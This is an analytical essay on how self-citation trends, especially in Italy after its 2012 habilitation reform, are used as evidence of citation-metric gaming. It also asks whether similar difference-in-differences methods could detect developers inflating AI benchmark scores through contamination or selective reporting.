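# Self-citation trends as evidence of metric gaming, and whether the same method would reveal gaming of AI benchmarks

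## Self-citations, benchmark scores and gaming

A self-citation is a reference in a scientific paper to earlier work by the same author or, more broadly, from the same journal, institution or country. Scholars have always cited themselves, mostly for good reasons. But universities and governments now use citation counts to decide whom to hire, promote or fund, so self-citation has also become a way for researchers to raise their own scores. Bibliometricians, who study science through its publication records, have looked for signs that researchers cite themselves for this purpose. Much of their evidence comes from comparing researchers whose careers depend on citations with similar researchers whose careers depend on them less.

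Developers of AI models report how their models score on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and buyers use the results to choose between models. In both academic research and AI development, people suspect metric gaming, which means raising a measured score by means that do not raise the quality it should indicate, or raise it much less.

### How citations become scores

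The simplest citation indicator is a plain count of how often other papers refer to an author's work. Every self-citation adds one to it.

The physicist Hirsch proposed a less crude number, the h-index, in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output* (2005). A scientist has an h-index of h if h of her papers have at least h citations each and the rest have no more than h. Suppose she has five papers with 10, 8, 5, 4 and 3 citations. Four of them have at least four, so her h-index is 4. One more citation to the fourth paper and two more to the fifth would raise her total count by a tenth and her h-index by a quarter, to 5.

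Hirsch expected self-citations to distort h less than the total citation count, because most go to papers too far above or below the threshold to affect h. He also saw that anyone who wanted a higher h would target their papers just below the threshold. Another physicist, Schreiber, tested this on his own record in *Self-citation corrections for the Hirsch index*. His h-index was 27, and one more citation to his 28th paper would have raised it. That paper was the first he had co-authored, and nobody else was likely to cite it again, so he would have had to cite it himself. Removing self-citations and citations by co-authors lowered his h-index by 18% and a younger colleague's by 46%.

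These were a few hand-checked records. *Are self-citations a normal feature of knowledge accumulation?* (Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière, 2023) covers 63 million articles and reports a smaller average effect. Authors' citations of their own work account for about 3 to 5% of their h-index, or 8 to 15% with citations by co-authors included. But some researchers would have half their current h-index without self-citations.

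Journals have a score too, the impact factor. Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) gives the formula that the company uses:

$$\text{2025 impact factor} = \frac{\text{citations in 2025 to anything the journal published in 2023 and 2024}}{\text{articles and reviews it published in 2023 and 2024}}$$

A journal with 4,806 such citations and 1,015 articles and reviews has an impact factor of 4.7. The numerator includes the journal's citations to itself. An editorial that cites twenty of the journal's recent papers therefore adds twenty to the numerator but nothing to the denominator, because editorials don't count as articles or reviews. A few extra citations can noticeably raise a small journal's impact factor. *Nefarious Numbers* (2010) describes a journal with 145 articles in the two-year period, where a single extra citation raised the impact factor by 1.7%. The article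 also reports widespread complaints from authors whom editors had asked or required to cite other papers from the editors' own journals.

Clarivate checks for excessive self-citation by ranking journals with and without their self-citations. If a journal's pattern is far outside the norm for its subject, Clarivate withholds its impact factor for a year. Twenty journals lost their impact factors in 2025, according to the news site Retraction Watch (2025), for excessive self-citation or for "citation stacking", in which one journal cites another at an unusually high rate.

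### Why scientists cite themselves

Researchers often build on their own earlier work. A physicist, for example, may cite a previous paper instead of describing the same apparatus again. Schreiber calls such self-citations completely legitimate. He is less sure about those that authors make because they know their own papers best, and he calls it disreputable to cite oneself to raise one's citation count. Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021), in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*, consider a self-citation illegitimate when the cited paper makes no real contribution to the content of the new one. They also mention that honest authors may cite themselves more to avoid a charge of self-plagiarism.

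Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière compared the abstracts of citing and cited papers and found that self-cited papers were closer in wording to the citing paper than papers by other researchers were. This suggests that most self-citations are not padding. The similarity fell sharply, however, among authors who devoted a large share of their references to their own work, which makes their self-citations more doubtful. Similar wording is only a rough guide to whether a paper needed the reference.

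### Two rates, and which one is harder to fake

To compare people or countries that publish different amounts, researchers convert the raw number of self-citations into one of two shares. The self-citation rate is the share of the citations an author receives that come from that same author. The self-reference rate is the share of the references an author gives that go to her own earlier work. The two rates can have the same numerator, but the difference in their denominators matters a good deal for catching padding.

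A hypothetical author publishes four papers in one year, each with 50 references. Ten of the 200 references are to her own earlier papers, so her self-reference rate is 5%. Those earlier papers receive 40 citations that year, ten from her and 30 from other people, so her self-citation rate is 25%. She then adds ten more self-references that her papers don't need.

- Her self-reference rate goes to 20 out of 210, or 9.5%. She can push it down again by citing more of other people's work, which costs her only some typing. Ninety extra references bring it below 7%, and 190 bring it back to exactly 5%.
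- Her self-citation rate goes to 20 out of 50, or 40%. No amount of typing helps here. To get back to 25% she needs 30 more citations from people who are not her.

Baccini and Petrovich (2023), in *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019*, argue on these grounds that the self-citation rate is better at revealing strategic behaviour. Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. They reason that the self-reference rate reflects an author's conduct because she controls both halves of it, while a low self-citation rate may only mean that she is famous. They have a point about famous authors, since one with 990 citations from others and ten from herself can double her self-citations and raise her rate only from 1% to 2%. But an author who controls both halves of a rate can also use that control to hide gaming, so Baccini and Petrovich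 seem to have the better argument when the aim is to detect it.

Even the self-citation rate can miss gaming, because a self-citation also draws other researchers' attention to the cited work. Abramo and colleagues quote a 2007 estimate by Fowler and Aksnes that each additional self-citation brings about one more citation from others after one year and about three more after five. If that held for the author above, her ten padded references would bring her 30 outside citations within five years. Her self-citation rate would then be back at 25% and would no longer reveal the padding, whereas after one year it would still be 33%. The result can therefore depend on the citation window, the span of years after publication in which one counts citations.

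The level of either rate is weak evidence of a person's honesty. Self-citation rates are highest at the start of a career, when hardly anyone else knows the work, and drop steeply over the first ten years or so. Self-reference rates start low and rise, because a beginner has no earlier work of her own to cite. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) reports estimates of self-citation from 10 to 40%, depending on the field. Big countries have higher rates than small ones because they have more domestic papers to cite. If a citation counts as a self-citation whenever the two papers share any author, a researcher's rate also includes her co-authors' self-citations. Abramo and colleagues found an Italian scientist with an apparent rate of 92% whose own self-citations came to less than 25%.

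Most of these things change slowly or change similarly everywhere, so a sudden rise after a rule change is stronger evidence of gaming than a high level. Baccini and Petrovich therefore look for countries that depart from the usual trend, such as Italy, which tied professorships to citation thresholds in 2012.

### How a benchmark score comes about

GPQA-Diamond, an older benchmark on which many developers have reported scores, consists of 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each. Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks independently of developers, has described how evaluators produce a score. The evaluator puts each question in a prompt that tells the model how to answer, and chooses how much randomness to allow in the model's output. A program then extracts the chosen letter from each answer and compares it with the key. The score is the percentage correct, usually averaged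 over several runs. If the model has to carry out a task, such as repairing faulty software, the evaluator also needs a scaffold (a program that runs the model and gives it tools), and a set of tests checks whether the repair works. Developers normally evaluate their own models and publish the scores in the announcement or the technical documentation.

Benchmark scores can vary a lot for honest reasons. Epoch AI got averages between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond from one model just by changing the prompt and the randomness setting, a spread too small to distinguish from chance with 198 questions. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, switching the scaffold changed scores by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Scores also depend on the test machine's computing resources. Anthropic describes how a brief spike in memory use can kill a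 run that would otherwise have succeeded.

Epoch AI found that most self-reported GPQA scores of models from 2023 to 2025 agreed closely with its own runs. This is good evidence against misreporting on that benchmark, but not against contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. A model trained on the questions or answers will score too high whether its maker or an independent evaluator runs the test.

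*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways contamination can happen. Training data comes largely from the web, which contains copies of benchmarks as well as blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Practitioners can also add benchmark items to the training data on purpose. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that contamination improves the usual training measurements, and that nothing in the training process distinguishes this gain from a real one.

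The remedy is to test models on questions they cannot have seen. A fresh test uses newly written questions that match a public benchmark in content and difficulty. For example, GSM1k, cited in *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), is a fresh test for GSM8k, a public set of mathematics problems. A hidden test uses questions that the evaluator keeps from developers. In summer 2026, the US standards agency NIST started a hidden-test programme called *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs them on data it keeps secret and publishes the results.

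### Gaming, improvement and error

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in the 1970s in connection with monetary policy, and writers on universities and, more recently, AI have adopted it. The law is a reasonable warning, but it can't be used to work out how much of a given increase to distrust. Targets also produce real effort. A professor who needs citations may write better papers, and a laboratory that wants a higher mathematics score may build a model that is better at mathematics. A higher score that comes with higher quality is an improvement, whatever the motive.

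Errors can also move a score in either direction without anyone intending it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) mentions benchmarks with wrong answers marked as correct, and distinguishes this from selective reporting, where a company publishes only its flattering results.

Contamination can be gaming, if developers copy the test questions into the training data on purpose, or an error, if they fail to notice them in a few billion web pages. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) concludes that the contamination it studied was probably accidental and that benchmark gains are partly shallow but not illusory. Citations have the same ambiguity. Clarivate withholds impact factors "without accusations of wrongdoing", and Abramo and colleagues note that a rise in self-citation need not be gaming, since authors who expect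 an evaluation may take more care to credit their own work.

Researchers can rarely tell from a single inflated score or padded reference list what its author intended, but they can check whether inflation increased where the rewards for it increased.

### Comparing changes

The standard way to test this is difference-in-differences. It needs an exposed group, whose rewards depend on the metric, and a comparison group of similar actors whose rewards depend on it less or not at all. In an invented example, country A starts to promote researchers by citation count and country B does not. Before the reform, the self-citation rate is 20% in A and 24% in B. Some years later, it is 27% in A and 26% in B.

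Looking only at the later levels, one would see a gap of a single point and shrug. Looking only at A, one would blame the reform for seven points. But B went up by two points without any reform, perhaps because databases began to cover more domestic journals, and presumably A would have done so too. The estimate is the difference between the two changes:

$$(27 - 20) - (26 - 24) = 5 \text{ percentage points.}$$

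This comparison removes the effects of constant differences between the countries, such as size or the mix of fields, and of changes that are equal in both. It assumes that without the reform, A would have moved in parallel with B, which nobody can observe. If A also doubled its number of doctoral students in the same years, young authors with few outside readers would push up its self-citation rate, and the method would wrongly attribute that increase to the reform. Even a sound estimate of five points measures only the reform's effect on self-citation, not how many of the added citations were undeserved.

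Applying the same method to AI would require laboratories that gain money or access from a benchmark score, comparable ones that don't, and a date when these incentives changed. It would also require a measure to replace self-citations. One candidate is the benchmark-specific gain, the part of a score increase that does not carry over to other tests of the same ability. This would be harder to measure, because citation databases list who cited whom, whereas the contamination in Olmo 3, the model examined in *Soft Contamination*, came to light only because its developers were unusually open about how they had made it.

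## Comparing countries over time: Italy and the fifty-country study

Italy is the closest real case to country A in the example above. A law of December 2010 reorganised its universities and created a national evaluation agency, ANVUR. The law also introduced the national scientific habilitation (ASN), a qualification researchers needed to apply for posts as associate or full professor. A ministerial decree of June 2012 set the criteria, and the first round drew 59,148 applications.

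In most sciences, medicine and engineering, ANVUR measured each candidate by number of journal articles, number of citations and a version of the h-index. Candidates had to exceed a threshold on two of the three before a committee of five would judge their work. The first thresholds were medians, so an aspiring full professor had to outscore half of the existing full professors on at least two measures. The professors on the committees had to pass thresholds too. In law, economics and most of the humanities, all three measures were counts of publications rather than citations.

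ANVUR counted self-citations in both citation-based numbers, so a candidate who was a few citations short could make up the difference by citing her own papers. Two candidates could also cite each other.

### Italy against ten other countries

Exchanges between colleagues don't show up in anyone's personal self-citation rate. To catch them, Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, treated each country as if it were a single author. They defined a country's inwardness as

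$$I_c = \frac{S_c}{C_c} \times 100$$

where $C_c$ is the number of citations to the papers that country $c$ published in a given year, and $S_c$ is the number of those citations in which the citing and the cited paper share at least one country. If a French team cites a paper by a French and an Italian author, that citation counts as domestic for France and also for Italy.

Since large countries have high rates anyway, Baccini and colleagues looked for a rise that other countries did not share. They took citation data for 2000 to 2016 from the Scopus database for the "G10", which despite its name has eleven members: Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States.

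Italy started at 20.62%, in sixth place, and until about 2009 it rose in parallel with the United Kingdom, Germany and France. It then rose faster than they did, reaching 30.73% by 2016, second only to the United States.

The paper gives each country's gain before and after 2008, which is enough to calculate a difference-in-differences estimate. The paper's averages include Italy, so the averages below exclude it.

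| Gain in inwardness (percentage points) | 2000–2008 | 2008–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.82 | 8.29 |
| Average of the other ten | 1.18 | 3.55 |
| Difference | 0.64 | 4.74 |

After 2008, Italy gained 4.74 points more than the comparison countries. It had already been gaining slightly faster before then, by 0.64 points over eight years, and subtracting that leaves an excess of about 4.1 points. The choice of comparison countries makes little difference, since the excess is still 3.9 points against only the United Kingdom, Germany and France, which had tracked Italy most closely.

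In the table these figures come from, Sweden and Switzerland have identical entries in every column, down to the second decimal, in both the preprint and the version published in the journal PLOS ONE. This looks like a copying error, but it hardly matters here because the excess is still 4.1 points with both countries left out.

If padding accounted for the whole excess, it would make up between 5% and 6% of citations to Italian papers from 2016. That is a lot for a whole country, because most of its researchers were not applying for anything in a given year.

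To check how likely a country is to stand out this much by chance, a permutation test treats each of the eleven in turn as the one that had the reform and calculates its excess over the other ten. Italy comes first with 4.1 points and Germany second with 1.1. But even if the reform had no effect, Italy would come first one time in eleven. The test therefore can't give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. That minimum would fall with more countries or more reforms, but it doesn't depend on the size of Italy's lead or on the 32 million papers behind the figures.

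Baccini and colleagues split the data into 27 fields and found that Italy had the largest increase after 2008 in 23 of them, so a single unusual field is unlikely to have produced the national figure. But the fields don't supply the missing cases, because they share a government, a university budget and a database. Anything else that happened to Italian research as a whole could have affected most of them at once.

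### What else could have raised Italy's inwardness

Baccini and colleagues' 2019 case for gaming is an argument by elimination. They reason that extra domestic citations are either a by-product of normal research or strategic. They consider two normal causes, find neither large enough, and conclude that researchers cited strategically. But the argument works only if there are no other normal causes.

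International collaboration is unlikely to explain Italy's high inwardness. Joint papers raise inwardness because citations from every partner country count as domestic, but Italy's share of joint papers stayed low and showed no unusual jump. By the end of the period, Italy had the lowest share of joint papers and the highest inwardness of the European countries in the group.

The other possible explanation is specialisation, since researchers who move to narrower topics have fewer colleagues to cite and so cite themselves more. Baccini and colleagues admit that they have no direct evidence against this. They find it implausible, which seems right, because Italian researchers in nearly all fields would have had to narrow their interests suddenly, alone among the eleven countries, and just when the rules changed.

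One cause missing from their list, growth in the number of Italian papers, is harder to dismiss. The ASN also rewarded the number of articles, so Italians had a reason to publish more. More Italian papers contain more references to Italian work, even if nobody pads a reference list. The 15,037 professors in the data of Abramo and colleagues published 23% more in 2013–2017 than in the five years before. If citations from Italian papers to Italian papers grew by 20% and citations from abroad stayed the same, inwardness would rise from 22% to 25.3%, which would explain most of the excess. This is a rough upper limit, because foreign researchers also published more and had more Italian papers to cite. But the reform could have caused at least part of the rise by increasing the number of papers rather than by changing what researchers chose to cite.

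Italy led in every field except physics and astronomy, earth and planetary sciences, nursing, and multidisciplinary research. The 23 fields it led therefore include economics, the social sciences, and the arts and humanities, where the ASN mostly did not count citations. Those fields are a natural comparison group within Italy, and if the thresholds were the whole cause, we would not expect Italy to lead there too. There are possible explanations for this result. Scopus covers Italian work in the humanities and social sciences poorly, as Baccini and colleagues warn, and engineers sometimes publish in economics journals. The national assessment of universities, which began in 2011, also used citation indicators. Still, these fields are at best weak support for an effect of the ASN, and they may be evidence against it.

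The rise appears to be real. The information scientist Ludo Waltman repeated the analysis with about a million papers from another database, the Web of Science, and reported "essentially the same results" (Singh Chawla, 2019, *Researchers in Italy are increasingly citing researchers in Italy*). This rules out a quirk of Scopus, but reveals little about why the rise happened.

Ciavarella and D'Antuono (2019), in *The real reasons behind Italy's rise in scientific citations*, disputed this interpretation. They used a list of the world's 100,000 most-cited scientists and compared citations over 1996–2017 with citations in 2017 alone. They found no substantial change in the weight of self-citations among these scientists, in Italy or elsewhere. But scientists at the top of their fields were unlikely to fall below a threshold set at the median. Ciavarella and D'Antuono themselves suspect that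 young researchers hoping to pass the ASN may have caused some of the increase, which is consistent with the incentive explanation.

### The window that shrank

Inwardness rose in all eleven countries, but most of the rise was probably an artefact of how citations were counted. Baccini and Petrovich, who wrote the 2019 paper with a third researcher, explained the problem in their later study of fifty countries. The earlier analysis counted citations up to 2016 regardless of when the cited papers had come out. Papers from 2000 had 17 years to collect citations, papers from 2008 had nine, and papers from 2016 had only one. Self-citations tend to arrive early, while other researchers need time to find and use a paper, so counting citations over fewer years gives a higher share of self-citations.

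In a hypothetical country whose citation habits never change, papers from any given year receive ten citations a year, four of them domestic in the first year and two in each later year.

| Papers published in | Years counted | Domestic citations | All citations | Inwardness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 17 | 36 | 170 | 21.2% |
| 2008 | 9 | 20 | 90 | 22.2% |
| 2016 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 40.0% |

Inwardness rises by a point in the first eight years and then by almost 18, even though nobody has done anything differently. The real figures follow a similar but milder pattern. The eleven countries gained an average of 1.24 points before 2008 and 3.98 after.

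Subtracting the other countries' change removes this artefact only if it is equally large everywhere. If Italian self-citations arrive slightly earlier in a paper's life than German ones, or if researchers abroad are slightly slower to notice Italian work, Italy's self-citation rate would rise relative to other countries' as the citation window shortened. This would happen mostly after 2008, when the effect is strongest. The excess of 4.1 points is therefore a rough estimate that could be too high or too low.

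Baccini and Petrovich fixed the problem by giving every year's papers the same two-year window, which covers the year of publication and the next. They kept it short because a long window blurs sudden changes. If 80 of 100 citations are self-citations in one year and 40 of 100 in each of the next two, the peak is 80% with a one-year window, 60% with a two-year window, and 53% with a three-year window.

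With the fixed window, the self-citation rate fell in most of the fifty countries between 1996 and 2019. A suggested reason is that self-citations have grown more slowly than the total number of references, which doubles roughly every twelve years because the number of papers in the world grows by about 4% a year and the average reference list by 1.8%. Italy was again the exception among the G10, and its rate diverged from those of the other ten countries from 2010 on. Windows of one and five years gave similar results. The shrinking window had therefore caused the general rise but not Italy's divergence.

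### A rise that began too early

The fixed window solves one problem but makes it harder to tell when citing behavior changed. When the 2019 paper came out, the president and the director of ANVUR objected in a written statement to Singh Chawla that Italy's inwardness had started to rise before 2010, so the regulations could not be to blame. Baccini and colleagues had already answered this objection in the paper with what they call the backward effect. A researcher who starts to pad her reference lists in 2013 will cite her papers from 2009 or 2011, which raises Italy's inwardness for those earlier years.

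This is a good answer for the 2019 data, where papers from 2009 went on collecting citations until 2016. It mostly fails with a two-year window, because the figure for 2010 then counts only citations made in 2010 and 2011, which nothing done in 2013 can affect. Abramo and colleagues look for gaming only from January 2013, because the criteria appeared in June 2012 and hardly anyone can write a paper and get it refereed and published within six months.

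If Italy diverged from the other countries in 2010, the thresholds of June 2012 did not start the divergence. The law of December 2010 might have, or the national assessment that began in 2011. In the preprint of their paper, Baccini and colleagues say the government announced in 2011 that the ASN would rely on citations. But even a researcher who acted on the first rumour would have had trouble getting many padded papers published before the end of 2011. Baccini and Petrovich treat the 2010 date as support for their view because it coincides with the reform, but the two dates seem a little too close together for the reform to have caused the change. Either the turning point was really a year or two later, which is quite possible because the annual figures fluctuate, or something else was already pushing up Italian self-citation when the reform arrived.

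### Objections to inwardness

Abramo and colleagues agree that Italian professors cited themselves more after the reform, but they think inwardness is a poor way to show it. They make four objections.

**Foreign citations count as Italian.** When an American team cites a paper by an Italian and an American, Italy's inwardness goes up even though no Italian cited the paper. Baccini and Petrovich did not reply to this objection directly, but their later study largely deals with it by computing two rates. The broad rate is inwardness with a fixed window. The narrow rate counts a citation only if it comes from one of the cited paper's own authors who works in the country in question. In their illustration, a Dutch-Italian paper receives five citations, four of them from papers with a Dutch or an Italian author, so the broad rate for the Netherlands is 80%. Only one of the five comes from the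 paper's own Dutch author, so the narrow rate is 20%. Italy stands out on both rates, and by the end of the period it had the highest narrow rate in the G10. But the narrow rate can't detect citation exchanges between colleagues who never write together, so there is still no clean measure of those.

The ratio can rise while self-citations fall. If a country goes from 25 domestic citations out of 100 to 20 out of 70, its inwardness rises from 25% to 28.6%. The shrinking citation window distorted the ratio in a similar way, by cutting off outside citations to recent papers. But a fall in self-citations can't explain Italy's rise in inwardness if total citations to Italian work also rose, because when the total and the domestic share both rise, the number of domestic citations must rise too. The 2019 paper reports that Italy's citation impact rose sharply, and the researchers called the rise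 "a mirage" in Times Higher Education only because so much of it was domestic.

Italy's inwardness figure includes people whom the ASN does not affect, such as company scientists, researchers at public institutes and scholars in the humanities. They may dilute a real effect, in which case the excess among people who needed the ASN would be larger than the national one. This is a fair argument for company scientists, but it is less convincing for economics and the humanities if Italy's inwardness also rose more than other countries' in those fields.

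Neither country study controls for other causes. With one reformed country out of eleven, a statistical model couldn't control for much anyway. Abramo and colleagues instead studied individual professors, who differ in age, rank, field and need for the ASN.

### Mapping fifty countries

The larger study covers every country with at least 100,000 papers in Scopus between 1996 and 2019. To find unusual trends without deciding in advance what to look for, Baccini and Petrovich compared the countries in pairs with the distance

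$$d(X,Y) = \sqrt{2\,\bigl(1-\rho(X,Y)\bigr)}$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are two countries' self-citation rates over the 24 years and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. The distance is 0 if the two series rise and fall in perfect step, about 1.41 if they are unrelated, and 2 if they move in exactly opposite directions.

This distance is unaffected by the level of the rates, which is useful because large countries tend to have higher ones. But it is also unaffected by the size of the changes. A steady fall from 40% to 20% and a steady fall from 21% to 20% have a distance of zero. A country can therefore look normal even though its rate barely moved, or anomalous because of a reversal involving few citations.

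Multidimensional scaling turns the distances between the 1,225 pairs of countries into a flat map on which countries with similar trends lie close together. Baccini and Petrovich drew one map for the broad rate and one for the narrow rate. On both, most countries form a dense cluster, and the same twelve lie outside it: Colombia, Egypt, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, Malaysia, Pakistan, Romania, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Ukraine. The growth of their research doesn't explain this. In most of the fifty countries the self-citation rate fell as the number of papers rose, but in these twelve the link was weak or, in Indonesia, reversed. This is also some evidence against the idea that Italy's rate rose only because it published more.

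China is within the main cluster on one map and far from it on the other. Between 1996 and 2018, its broad rate rose by 24.1 points while its narrow rate fell by 22. This means that Chinese researchers cited themselves relatively less and other papers from China much more. Baccini and Petrovich interpret the growing gap as a sign of international success because they attribute it mainly to joint papers that the partner countries cite.

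Their own definitions make this doubtful. When a team in Shanghai cites an unconnected team in Beijing, the citation counts towards the broad rate but not the narrow one, even if no foreign researcher is involved. Only 18% of China's papers in the period had a foreign co-author. A country whose output has multiplied will produce many such domestic citations without any gaming. Organised citation exchange would produce them too, and the two rates can't be used to distinguish between these causes. The Chinese figures do show that the choice between a broad and a narrow measure can reverse the direction of a trend.

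### Incentives close to the individual

Baccini and Petrovich then looked into the twelve countries' research policies and found that all twelve had introduced direct or indirect rewards for publications or citations. In some cases, the policies closely match the self-citation trends. A 2007 Malaysian plan aimed to improve the quality of academics' publications, and its only indicator was the percentage of staff with at least 100 citations. Malaysia's self-citation rates began to rise in the following years. In 2017 Indonesia introduced a score called SINTA, which combines papers, citations and the h-index and affects grants, promotions and salaries. Several top scorers turned out to have inflated their results by citing themselves excessively or by joining networks of authors who cited one another.

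Other matches are looser. Thailand's 2009 programme selected universities by their world ranking and the impact factors of their publications. Iran's rules made promotion and even graduation depend on publishing papers, not on being cited. Colombia tied salaries to research output in 2002 but did not begin to measure citations until 2009. Because the policies started at different times between 2002 and 2017 and offered several kinds of reward, it is not hard to find one that precedes a change in a self-citation trend.

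The most interesting claim in the study concerns countries that did not stand out. Belgium, Croatia and Sweden use citation indicators when they evaluate their universities, and their trends are normal. Baccini and Petrovich infer that what matters is how close the reward comes to a researcher's own pay and career. An Italian who failed the ASN could not become a professor. A Swede who cites herself ten more times adds a tiny amount to a formula that pays her university. (They also name Bulgaria as a normal case, but Bulgaria is not among the fifty countries.)

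More countries support this than Ciavarella and D'Antuono mention. They cite a survey that lists ten countries whose funding systems used bibliometric indicators of some kind. Nine of these are among the fifty: Belgium, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Norway, Poland, Slovakia and Sweden. None of the nine is anomalous. This is reasonable evidence that university funding formulas do not visibly change a country's citing habits.

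The evidence for the other half of the claim, that personal rewards do change them, is much weaker. Baccini and Petrovich reconstructed the policies of the twelve anomalous countries in detail but did nothing comparable for the normal ones. A country that paid or promoted individuals for citations and still had a normal trend would be evidence against their claim, and they did not look for one. Such countries may well exist, since over 24 years many governments and universities have tried personal incentives. Finding a reward in every anomalous country is weak evidence until we know how often an equally thorough search would find one in Spain, Turkey or South Korea.

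A fairer test would not take much work. Someone who has not seen the self-citation trends would record when citations began to count in each of the fifty countries, and whether they counted for a person or for an institution. Researchers would compare the countries with and without personal rewards only after this record was complete. The test would also get around the limit of one in eleven, because it would include many exposed countries with different starting dates. Baccini and Petrovich don't claim to have shown cause and effect, and they name the closeness of incentives as a question for further research.

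Italy may soon provide a test of the incentive explanation. On 24 July 2026 the country's official journal, the Gazzetta Ufficiale (2026), published a law that replaces the ASN with new requirements for scientific productivity and qualification. A committee record of the lower house, the Camera dei deputati (2026), describes the aim as a much leaner system. If the explanation is right and the new requirements leave out citations, or at least self-citations, Italy's self-citation rate should move back towards its neighbours' rates. With a two-year citation window, the first sign could appear in papers from 2027, once citations from 2028 have been counted.

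## Following individual researchers before and after a rule change

Italy's rules took effect for everyone at the same time, but a national average mixes academics who needed citations with academics who didn't. An assistant professor a few citations short of the ASN threshold had a strong reason to cite herself. An associate professor who had already qualified for a full professorship had much less reason, and so did a historian in a field where citations didn't count. If the ASN caused the rise in self-citation, the rise should be largest among people who still needed citations.

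With data on individuals, researchers can check this within one country and account for innocent reasons to self-cite more, such as having written more papers or settled on a narrower topic.

### Four fields, one of which ignored citations

*Self-citations as strategic response to the use of metrics for career decisions* (Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues, 2019) followed 886 Italian scientists from 2002 to 2014. It covered three fields in which the ASN counted citations (genetics, psychiatry and managerial engineering) and one in which it counted only publications (applied economics). The economists are the comparison group, and they have an advantage over the foreign countries in the previous section because they worked under the same government and often in the same universities as the scientists in the other three fields.

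*Using citation metrics as part of academic recruitment decisions* (2018), the researchers' summary of their study, lists the increases between 2011 and 2014. The last column shows the approximate starting level, calculated by dividing each absolute increase by the percentage increase.

| Field and rank | Increase | Extra self-citations per article | Implied level in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managerial engineering, assistant professors | 179% | 0.85 | 0.5 |
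| Managerial engineering, associate professors | 91% | 0.63 | 0.7 |
| Managerial engineering, full professors | 43% | 0.55 | 1.3 |
| Psychiatry, assistant professors | 73% | 1.88 | 2.6 |
| Psychiatry, associate professors | 61% | 1.24 | 2.0 |
| Genetics, assistant professors | 33% | 0.75 | 2.3 |

The 179% increase looks large mainly because assistant professors in managerial engineering had hardly cited themselves before. In absolute terms, assistant professors in psychiatry added more than twice as many self-citations. Within each field, though, the increase was larger for people with more promotions ahead of them. It was also larger for scientists whom others cited relatively little, who were the most likely to miss a threshold.

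Seeber and colleagues found no significant increase in self-citation in applied economics. The incentive explanation predicts this result, but the evidence is weaker than it seems, because with an average of about 220 people per field, a modest rise could easily fail to reach significance. A better test would be whether self-citation rose significantly more in the other fields than in economics. The data also end only two years after the criteria came out, and economics journals are slow to publish. Abramo and colleagues add that three fields are too few for general conclusions when the ASN counted citations in 109.

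*The practice of self-citations* (Peroni, Ciancarini and colleagues, 2019), a broader study, seems at first to contradict the result for economics. It covers 35,673 articles by people who had applied in the first ASN round. In 21 of 24 disciplines, there were more self-citations per article after the end of 2012 than before it. In ten disciplines the rise was clear and exceeded the earlier trend, and for these Peroni and colleagues suspect the ASN was responsible. The ten include the social sciences and the arts and humanities, where the ASN mostly did not count citations. Peroni and colleagues suggest that the habit spread there from fields where self-citation helped applicants.

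The arts and humanities had the largest rise, from 1.66 to 4.33 self-citations per article, but the later figure comes from only nine articles. The study also sorts articles by the subject of the journal rather than by the author's ASN field, so a computer scientist's article in a humanities journal counts as humanities, even though its author may well have needed citations. Economics was one of the few disciplines without a rise when Peroni and colleagues compared 2013–2016 with the four years before, which agrees with Seeber and colleagues after all. Neither result settles whether people in unexposed fields changed their habits.

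In *The impact of the national assessment exercises on self-citation rate*, Scarpa, Bianco and Tagliafico (2018) examined about 7,000 academics, all in engineering, and found a clear peak in self-citation in 2013. That was the first full year after the criteria appeared, so the timing suggests a possible link. But the study had no comparison group, and the engineers' output roughly doubled in ten years, which gave them many more of their own papers to cite. The ASN also does not quite explain a peak, because the incentive remained in 2014.

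### Fifteen thousand professors

Abramo and colleagues studied 15,037 professors in fields where the ASN counted citations, all of whom held posts continuously from 2001 to 2017. For each year from 2008 on, they counted how often a professor's new papers cited her own papers from the preceding eight years, then divided by the number of new papers to account for growing output. They ignored citations that her co-authors made without her.

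Self-citations per paper differs from both rates introduced earlier. A professor can lower her self-reference rate by adding references to other people's work, but doing so does not lower her self-citations per paper. That measure does tend to rise when reference lists get longer, even if the share of self-references stays the same.

The size of the increase depends on how it is measured. Total self-citations rose by 41% between 2008–2012 and 2013–2017, but the number of papers also grew, so self-citations per paper rose only 15%, from 1.74 to 2.00. Averaging over professors, so that the most prolific don't dominate, gives an increase of 20.9%. After adjusting for the professors' circumstances, Abramo and colleagues found an increase of 9.5%.

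The adjustment uses a statistical model for counts:

$$\log\frac{\mu_{it}}{n_{it}} = \beta_1 x_{1it} + \dots + \beta_p x_{pit} + v_i$$

Here $\mu_{it}$ is the expected number of self-citations by professor $i$ in year $t$, and $n_{it}$ is the number of papers she published that year. The $x$ terms describe her circumstances, including her field, her rank and how much she has published. The term $v_i$ is her personal tendency to self-cite, which stays the same from year to year. The model is a negative binomial, which allows actual counts to scatter more widely around the expected number than the simplest model of counts would.

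Because the left side is a logarithm, each circumstance multiplies the expected number of self-citations by a factor. One of the $x$ terms is 0 through 2012 and 1 from 2013 on, and its factor is 1.095. So the professors made 9.5% more self-citations per paper after the reform than the model would otherwise predict.

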